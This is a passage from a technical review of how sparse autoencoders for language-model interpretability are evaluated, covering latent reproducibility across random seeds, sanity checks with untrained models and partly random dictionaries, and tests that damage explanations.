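If latents capture features of the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find mostly the same features, but a low loss does not guarantee that they will.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of SAEs, and about 10% in 5% or fewer.

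The next table shows how these shares varied with the design and the number of active latents.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in 5% of runs or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

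Among TopK SAEs, those with better reconstruction had less reproducible latents. The standard SAE reconstructed worst and had by far the most reproducible latents. JumpReLU mostly avoided this trade-off, so it does not always hold. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from latents that had recurred in many runs. After brief tuning, these SAEs reached nearly the usual explained variance.

Deleting the latents that rarely recur did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region up differently, as two maps can cover the same area with differently rotated grids. They reproduced the effect on artificial data with 20 true features squeezed into a plane. The SAEs found the plane, but the latents inside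 it recurred only about 25% of the time. On this account, the region is a real property of the model, but the individual latents in it are partly an accident of the starting weights, which matters to anyone trying to explain one of them.

Song and colleagues measure agreement between whole dictionaries. They pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and take the average:

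PW-MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

PW-MCC stands for Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, n is the number of latents, aᵢ and bⱼ are the directions of a matched pair, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is an average similarity, not the share of latents that recur, and three pairs with similarities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.52 would also average 0.80. The score is also close to a best case, since the team selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

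Agreement was much lower for rare latents, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequently active. This weakens the argument for large dictionaries somewhat, because two runs are least likely to represent in the same way the rare concepts that large dictionaries are meant to add. Results on artificial data suggest that too many latents can also cause disagreement. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the best 80 latents matched the features closely (0.95), but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, an SAE can represent each feature well in several ways.

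Agreement between runs has to be compared with chance, because even a random direction has some similarity to its closest match in a large dictionary. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, the closest match to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similarities between runs within 1.5% of such a random baseline, in SAEs whose reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. These SAEs were trained with little compute. Longer training increased the agreement between their directions, but agreement about when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly.

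Ghosh and colleagues found a similar lag when they compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, they counted the latents that matched one in the reference with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Standard ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
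| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. After 5 million tokens, one standard SAE scored 99.3% on loss recovered, compared with 99.5% for its reference. The SAEs in each comparison may also have shared their starting weights, since two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same position in both dictionaries. If so, fully independent runs might agree even less.

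Auto-interpretability scores did not rise consistently with the amount of training data, and in several settings SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the reference. The score did rise during training in Chanin's audit, which followed individual SAEs instead of comparing separate ones. Whether the score passes a training check may therefore depend on how researchers set up the check.

Reproducible latents can still be wrong, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because two runs can make the same mistake. Absorption may well be an example, since the training objective favors leaving the S latent inactive on "short" in every run. But latents that do not recur across runs are poor candidates for the features the model uses.

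### What size and loss can check

Dictionary size and loss are most defensible as reference variables for metrics of describability, meaning how clearly each latent can be described. Such a metric should probably rise with dictionary size, at least up to the 65,000 latents that SAEBench covers, because splitting produces simpler latents. This prediction does not extend to how easily a person can understand the whole SAE, since the number of descriptions grows too. The prediction that describability rises as loss falls is reasonable only within one design at a fixed λ, and much of the evidence for it comes from the same changes in dictionary size.

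How a faithfulness metric should change with dictionary size, loss and training steps depends on what it tests. A larger dictionary with a lower loss captures more of the activations and probably more rare concepts, so a coverage metric should improve, but a sensitivity or absorption metric should get worse. Reproducibility generally improves with training, so training steps are a better reference variable for it than loss. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of latents still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens, so a reproducibility metric should level off before it reaches a perfect score.

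Usefulness depends on the task. A large dictionary is attractive for finding a rare concept, while a smaller or Matryoshka SAE may be suited to removing a common one by deleting a few latents. Neither dictionary size nor loss predicts in general which SAE will do better.

A researcher who wants to use either variable as a check should therefore say beforehand which way the metric ought to move. A good test of sensitivity would probably have failed Anthropic's check against loss. If a sensitivity test's score rose between 65,000 and a million latents, that would be a reason to doubt the test.

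## Scores on language models that were never trained

Training steps, dictionary size and loss are properties of the SAE, but researchers can also change the model the SAE is trained on. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a metric that tracks learned features should give clearly lower scores to latents from its SAE than to latents from a trained model's SAE. The auto-interpretability score failed this test in 2025. The test comes from research on image classifiers, where later work showed that its results can be misleading.

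### The original test on image classifiers

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, and its maps look much cleaner. Nobody has correct maps to compare them with, so people can easily come to favour a method because its maps look good.

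In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared each method's maps for a trained network with its maps for the same network after randomising the weights. They randomised the layers from the top down until nothing learned was left, and also randomised single layers on their own. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A method whose maps hardly change in such tests can't help anyone find out what a network has learned.

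Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no classifier. Integrated gradients maps still showed the object's outline, but the signs of their values were scrambled, so their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero unless the team ignored the signs.

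Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that when a random network and a trained network produce similar maps, both maps may be right. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. The similarity would then come from the images rather than from a fault in the method.

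They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for random and trained networks differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs with a random network, but only the espresso with the trained network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. The evidence is mainly example maps, but the objection is sound without them.

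A useless method can also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, one of the measures of similarity that Adebayo and colleagues had used. For two maps A and B, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. A method that outputs random noise has a covariance of about zero between any two maps, so the factor is close to zero. This counts as an excellent result, because the maps changed completely, but they never explained anything. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients in a different test, which blurs parts of an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes as the map predicts.

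A random network is therefore a good null model only if the right answer for it differs from the one for the trained network. This condition is harder to meet with language models than it seems.

### Five versions of each language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, ran the corresponding test on SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model starts by looking up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. The five conditions differ in which weights and embeddings are random:

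- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Re-randomised, including embeddings: random numbers replace every weight, but each weight matrix keeps its original mean and variance.
- Re-randomised, excluding embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings and the matrix that produces its output.
- Step 0: the random weights with which Pythia's training began.
- Control: the trained model, with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

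In the control, the word "dog" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text. A working score should be at chance on this control.

The team trained the SAEs normally in every condition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers tests that instead put random parts inside the SAE. The team used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for every number in the activation, or 262,144 latents for the largest model. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text.

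They sampled 100 latents at random from each SAE. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the explanations and then scored them, mainly by fuzzing. They report AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1.

### The scores

The random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and all scored far above the control. This held across model sizes and for both detection and fuzzing.

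Heap and colleagues plot the average scores without listing them, but they give individual scores for 16 randomly chosen latents per condition, two from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. These average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the control. The samples are too small to distinguish averages that differ by 0.02 or 0.03, but the control's average is clearly lower than the rest.

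The next table splits the same latents into earlier and later layers, so each figure is an average over eight latents. It also includes token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to.

| Condition | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
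| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model scored below all three random ones. Eight latents are weak evidence on their own, but Heap and colleagues also noticed a decline in the trained model's later layers in the full sample. A researcher who relied on the score might therefore prefer the later layers of a random model to those of the trained one.

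The similarity does not seem to depend on the particular settings. The pattern was much the same when the team trained SAEs for two of the models on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents for Pythia-160M. They repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the smallest model.

The random models also scored closer to the trained model than the control did on reconstruction measures such as explained variance. The exception is loss recovered, which is meaningless for a random model because the model predicts text very poorly whether it runs on its own activations or on the SAE's reconstruction of them.

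On Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on only 1 million tokens had slightly lower auto-interpretability scores in the earliest layers and much lower scores in later ones. The score can therefore depend on how long the SAE was trained, even though it barely depends on whether the language model was trained. A check on training steps varies only the SAE's training, so an SAE for a random model could probably pass it too.

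The team also trained very small SAEs, with two latents per activation dimension instead of 64 and four active latents instead of 32. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed similar. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) had found that the score generally rises with dictionary size, so this check's result may also depend on which SAEs a researcher compares. Here the change in the number of active latents could have offset the change in size.

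### What the latents respond to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in ways the score did not reflect. Their published examples suggest that many latents in the random models only detect a particular token.

One latent in the step-0 model responds to the string "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its strongest examples concern tennis coaches, Asics shoes and devices for practising medical tasks. Another latent, from a re-randomised model, responds to the ampersand and has a perfect AUROC of 1.

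By contrast, the five excerpts given for a latent from layer 20 of the trained model all feature actresses, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. No single token would identify this group, so the model has presumably learned something about the names. The explainer did not identify the connection and described the latent as responding to parts of surnames. The latent scored 0.90, lower than the ampersand latent.

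To measure this difference, the team took the examples that activate a latent most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of zero, and one that splits its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The values in the table seem to be on a smaller scale, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

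Entropy rises from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts, but stays low in every layer of the random models. Entropy therefore distinguishes trained from random models in the later layers, where a high auto-interpretability score does not show that a model was trained.

But entropy would be a poor metric by itself. The control has the highest average in the table because its latents respond to a meaningless mixture of tokens. The trained model's later layers have the same average as the control's. Researchers need both entropy and explanation scores to tell the conditions apart. Latents in the control have high entropy and chance-level scores. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responds to, the worse its explanation tends to be. Only the trained model also has latents that respond to many tokens and still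 have good explanations.

Even this combination covers only one kind of learning. A model could learn to represent the word "bank" differently near rivers and near money, but a latent for the financial sense would have an entropy of zero. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not claim that entropy measures abstractness directly.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues suggest two compatible explanations for why an SAE can find anything in a random network. Text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or the networks may create or strengthen such structure themselves.

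Preservation is easy to see for a single layer without nonlinearities. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where D holds the directions of many features and z has only a few entries that are not zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can therefore search for the new directions in the same way as the old ones.

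To test whether random networks also add structure, the team built artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed this data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network, and measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given explained variance before and after. Before the network, the artificial data allowed much sparser SAEs than the noise did. Afterwards, the difference was small, which suggests that random networks make their outputs look fairly sparse whatever the input. A random network also increased the apparent sparsity of real word vectors.

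The team leaves open which explanation matters more, but the control helps to answer this for the auto-interpretability score, because the control's latents scored at chance. A network may be able to turn noise into something sparse, but nobody can describe the result in terms of the text if the noise is unrelated to it. The high scores in the random models must therefore depend on each token having a consistent embedding. Structure added by the network could still account for much of the good reconstruction.

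The design of the models probably helps as well. Each layer of a language model such as Pythia adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on that total. A token's embedding therefore remains part of the sum in every later layer, even if all the layers are random. Binder and colleagues describe a similar effect in image classifiers with connections that skip layers. When they randomised the weights at one layer, the classifier's outputs stayed significantly correlated with the original ones.

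### Whether the scores are wrong

Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies here too. A latent that is active only on "vegetables" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has been trained. If the score measures only describability, a high score for this latent is correct. Adebayo and colleagues made the related point, about images, that random networks have non-trivial representations, so an explanation may reveal something about a network's architecture even if it reveals nothing about its training.

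On this reading, the score tracks how legible a latent is, and the mistake is treating legibility as evidence of learned computation. This is probably mostly right, but some of the high scores are hard to defend even as measures of legibility. Of the 48 explanations listed with scores for random models, at least a dozen name two or more unrelated words. One explanation, that a latent responds to "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", scored 0.92. Such a latent is predictable, but it responds to unrelated things, as do the polysemantic neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace.

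Another latent is active on the letters "cou", as in "couple", in all five of its excerpts. The explainer described it as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, and this explanation scored 0.95. Either the latent also responds to words of thanks in other passages, or the scorer found the right answers without much help from the explanation.

How much the failed test counts against the score depends on what a researcher wants the score to measure. In the earlier invented example, failing a null-model test would lower the odds that a metric tracks interpretability rather than a correlate from about 1.19:1 to 0.3:1. That drop is reasonable if "interpretability" means capturing what the model has learned. If it means being easy to describe, a valid metric might well fail, because the random model's latents are often easy to describe, so failing would hardly change the odds.

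Heap and colleagues first wrote that their results suggest SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In their January 2026 revision, they claim only that high average scores are insufficient proof that SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones, not that SAEs fail to do so. The experiment supports this narrower claim much better, since the entropy results point to a real difference between latents from trained and random models.

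### Comparisons that did find a difference

Heap and colleagues discuss earlier comparisons that did find differences between trained and random networks, including one by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer language model. That model's small size may partly explain the different result, because scores in the Pythia experiment rose with model size in every condition except the control. Bricken and colleagues also trained their SAEs on neuron activations instead of the residual stream, so the token's embedding was not directly part of what the SAEs had to reconstruct. These two studies don't show which difference mattered.

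The other comparison, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used models that predict moves in board games. It tested whether latents correspond to facts about the board, such as which piece stands on a square. The model's input is only a list of moves, so it has to compute the position from all the moves so far. A latent that detects the latest move cannot do this. The test therefore meets the condition that Yona and Greenfeld's objection implies, because a random network's simple features do not correspond to these facts about the board.

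A similar test for ordinary text would need properties that no single token reveals, such as whether a given word falls inside a quotation, which depends on the punctuation before it. A latent for "vegetables" would be useless for this, even if it scored well on describability. But researchers would need to know the right answers in advance, and they don't know them for most of what a language model might learn.

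## Scores of dictionaries with random parts

Another kind of null model leaves the language model unchanged and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used this kind to test four common metrics in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026 and later revised. They first used artificial data to study the simpler question of whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features.

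### Good reconstruction without the right features

The team built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, each with a random direction. As in Chanin's artificial data, each sample is a sum of a few features with random strengths:

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. This test uses 32 features per dimension, which is closer to the number of latents per dimension in SAEs for language models than the two or so typically used in earlier tests of this kind.

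In the constant setting, every feature is active with probability 0.00625. In the long-tailed setting, the probabilities range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, which is more like real text. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature's direction.

In the constant setting, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found three and Matryoshka found one. Those three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. The team suggests that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents for every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

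An SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because it chooses a different set for each sample. There are so many ways to pick 20 directions out of 3,200 that some combination will come fairly close to almost any point in 100 dimensions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example using real data that describes places on the Earth's surface numerically. An SAE with 1,024 random directions, 16 of them active per pixel, explained 78% of the variance in one dataset. The first 16 principal components, which are the best 16 directions if every pixel has to use the same ones, explained 70%. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed the data better than either.

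In the long-tailed setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. The paper does not report what share of activations these account for, but its stated probabilities imply about 59% for the most frequent 9% of features and nearly 99% for the most frequent 43%. Much of the explained variance could therefore come from features that the SAEs did recover, which makes the low recovery figures less damning than they look. Still, the features TopK recovered account for a much larger share of activations, and explained variance did not reflect that difference.

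Explained variance can still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data from Chanin's audit, using the same four designs at two levels of sparsity. They emphasise that most designs recovered features poorly despite high explained variance. But ranking their eight results by explained variance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average similarity to the true features, with a rank correlation of 0.98. With 20 active latents, for instance, TopK had an explained variance of 0.90 and an average similarity of 0.64, while Matryoshka had 0.77 and 0.31.

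### Three SAEs with random parts

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so the team could not count how many an SAE recovered. They instead compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each latent has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts the encoder, which determines when the latent is active.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and never change. Training adjusts the latent's direction and the threshold above which it is active.
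- Soft-frozen decoder: each latent starts with a random direction that can move, but only as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while others used layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and trained on 500 million tokens. Each restricted version trained on the same data in the same order as its ordinary counterpart.

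The random directions in the frozen decoder contained some information about the real activations. For each baseline, the team tried drawing directions uniformly and drawing them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. They used whichever method worked better, which was matching the covariance for the frozen decoder and drawing uniformly for the other two baselines. Matching the covariance raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 in a BatchTopK SAE.

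### The RAVEL editing task

The team measured explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each one. Half the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, the team chose the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a classifier on it. Guessing would again score 0.5.

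Causal editing used RAVEL, the test from Chanin's audit in which an edit should change one fact about an entity and no others. To move Paris to Japan, the procedure is:

1. Run the SAE on the model's activations for "Paris" and for "Tokyo".
2. Train a mask that selects which latents should take their values from "Tokyo" instead of "Paris".
3. Decode the altered latents and put the result back into the model.
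4. Check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The score is the average of two rates:

RAVEL = (cause + isolation) / 2

Cause is how often the targeted fact changes, and isolation is how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would have a cause rate of 0 and an isolation rate near 1, so it would score about 0.5. A score slightly above 0.5 is therefore poor.

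### The scores

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents per token. The figures are averages over three random seeds, except for auto-interpretability, which the team measured in a single run.

| Version | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
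| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

(The paper plots the two missing averages without listing them.)

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 on auto-interpretability (against 0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on editing (against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, but the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose auto-interpretability score is given as 0.88 in the text. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing, not much better than an edit with no effect. Picking the best baseline for each metric therefore understates the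 trained SAE's advantage over any single baseline.

The fully frozen versions also reconstructed much worse. For JumpReLU SAEs, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and to 0.61 with a frozen encoder. The soft-frozen versions reconstructed about as well as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design.

Probing with five latents separated trained SAEs from the baselines more clearly than probing with one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the best baseline's accuracy was 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained SAE's. These percentages understate the difference because guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5. In the table, the frozen decoder's advantage over guessing is about 15% smaller than the trained SAE's (a difference of 0.05 out of 0.35).

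The editing results look different in the other two settings. The next table again shows BatchTopK SAEs.

| Version | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On layer 19 and on Llama, even the fully trained SAE scored close to 0.5 on editing. That is too low for the baselines' similar scores to show much about what the trained SAE had learned. In one failed run, a JumpReLU SAE for Llama with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Only layer 12 provides a real test of the editing metric, and there the metric distinguished the fully frozen versions from the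 trained SAE but not the soft-frozen one.

### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

The case against the metrics therefore depends heavily on the soft-frozen decoder and on whether its directions are still essentially random. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after tracking an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. After 10%, most still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their starting point. The team suspects that SAEs reconstruct well mainly by making tiny adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training.

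They calculate that the chance of a given feature's direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. A soft-frozen SAE will therefore practically never contain a latent that points exactly along a given feature.

But a latent can be far from an exact match and still have learned a great deal. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much room the limit leaves. Let s be a latent's starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training could move the latent to

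w = 0.8s + 0.6u

This direction has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its similarity to s is 0.8, which is within the limit, and its similarity to u is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Almost any feature is therefore nearly perpendicular to a latent's starting direction, and training can raise their similarity from around 0.02 to around 0.6.

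Several latents together could also represent a feature better than any one of them alone. Suppose four equally active latents with unrelated starting directions all lean towards u in this way. In their sum, the contributions along u add up directly, while the random parts point in different directions and add up more slowly. The sum has a similarity of about 0.83 to u.

These calculations show only what the soft-frozen SAEs could have learned, but the reconstruction results suggest that the movement mattered. Starting from evenly random directions, a BatchTopK SAE explained 43% of the variance with a frozen decoder and 79%, nearly twice as much, with a soft-frozen one. The only difference was that the soft-frozen decoder's directions could move within the limit.

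The limit still rules out close matches between latents and features. Of 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.09, and training within the limit could raise this to about 0.67, short of the 0.8 that counted as recovery in the artificial data. If a soft-frozen SAE edits facts as well as a fully trained one, a good RAVEL score cannot be evidence that any single latent points in nearly the same direction as a feature of the model.

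All three versions are imperfect null models. The soft-frozen SAE reconstructs nearly as well as a trained one but may have learned a lot. The fully frozen SAEs have learned less, but they reconstruct so much worse that a metric that tracked only reconstruction quality could distinguish them from a trained SAE.

### Which part of the SAE a metric depends on

The frozen decoder has another weakness as a test of auto-interpretability and sparse probing. Chanin's test with shuffled directions showed that both scores depend only on when latents are active. In the frozen and soft-frozen decoder versions, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, so high scores are not very surprising.

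The frozen encoder is a fairer test, because training can change a latent's threshold but not what it responds to. Auto-interpretability scores did differ here. Only about 30% of the latents in the BatchTopK version scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The score for probing with one latent fell from 0.72 to 0.64. This agrees with Heap and colleagues' finding that the auto-interpretability score depends more on the SAE's training than on the language model's.

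The random encoder still did surprisingly well. One of its latents had the description "names of sports teams", though the examples were chosen from the highest-scoring latents. A trained language model tends to give related words similar activations, so a latent with random weights and a high threshold may happen to respond mostly to one group of related words.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary, since with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. This is plausible for probing, which searches for the best latent. It cannot explain the average auto-interpretability scores, because the team drew those latents at random.

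The team also compared trained SAEs for CLIP, an image model, with untrained ones. Every part of an untrained SAE is random, so there is no question of which part has learned something. However, the paper shows only example images for this comparison and gives no scores.

### Evidence that trained directions matter

A test that depends on the directions themselves gave a different result. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) evaluates SAEs on specific tasks by comparing them with dictionaries built from labelled concepts. One task is indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

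*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones when researchers tried to control the model's behaviour on this task by editing a few latents. The review accepts that an SAE can score highly on the metrics Korznikov and colleagues tested even if its directions change little during training, but notes that other tests do distinguish such SAEs from fully trained ones.

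Some evidence also suggests that trained directions contain learned structure even when an SAE performs poorly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a TopK SAE's decoder as the starting point for another method of finding directions, in small problems where the result could be scored against the right answer. Starting from the decoder, the method began with a score of 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. Starting from random directions, it began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The advantage over random directions was smaller for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

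### The revised conclusion and the proposed protocol

Korznikov and colleagues have revised their conclusions from these experiments. In the first version's abstract, they wrote that "SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted with that version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". In the revised abstract, they conclude that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They now describe the work as "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They also specify that three of the four designs recovered 7% to 9% of the artificial features. The first abstract gave 9% for SAEs in general and did not mention TopK's better result.

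The revision is an improvement because similar scores cannot support the original conclusion. If a trained SAE and a partly random one score the same, the trained SAE may have learned nothing useful, or the metric may fail to detect what it learned. The second explanation would undermine the metric but leave open how good the SAE is. The drop with a random encoder and the result on indirect object identification both suggest that training does add something.

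For new SAE designs, the team proposes a protocol with four steps:

1. Train all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE.
2. Evaluate them on every metric offered as evidence that the SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds where possible.
4. Consider the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

At the scale of these experiments, each SAE took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the baselines add about 36 hours for each seed. Most research groups could run them, and doing so would prevent anyone from presenting a probing accuracy of 0.72 as impressive when a frozen decoder reaches 0.69.

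The protocol does not specify how large the gap between a trained SAE and a baseline should be, and a baseline that fails to train is easy to beat. The failed Llama run used the initialisation that the protocol recommends for frozen decoders. Researchers would also need to match each metric to a baseline that randomises the part of the SAE it depends on. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on the encoder, so they need the frozen-encoder baseline, while editing depends on both the encoder and the decoder. Researchers should also report the score of an edit that changes nothing alongside each editing score, so that readers can tell whether the trained SAE did well enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

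## Checks that damage the explanation

Researchers can also damage the explanation while leaving the language model and the SAE unchanged. If a unit fires on pictures of pets, "pet" should score higher than "dog", which is too narrow, and "animal", which is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng built two tests on this idea in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Both tests treat an explanation as a set of labels on the inputs it covers. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels. The extra-labels test adds labels to random other inputs until the number of labels has about doubled. The explanation's score should fall in both tests.

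These tests vary the quality of the explanation directly by damaging it at random. The only assumption needed is that the original explanation is roughly right, so that random damage makes it worse. Longer training, a larger dictionary or a lower loss need not produce better latents.

### Precision, recall and F1

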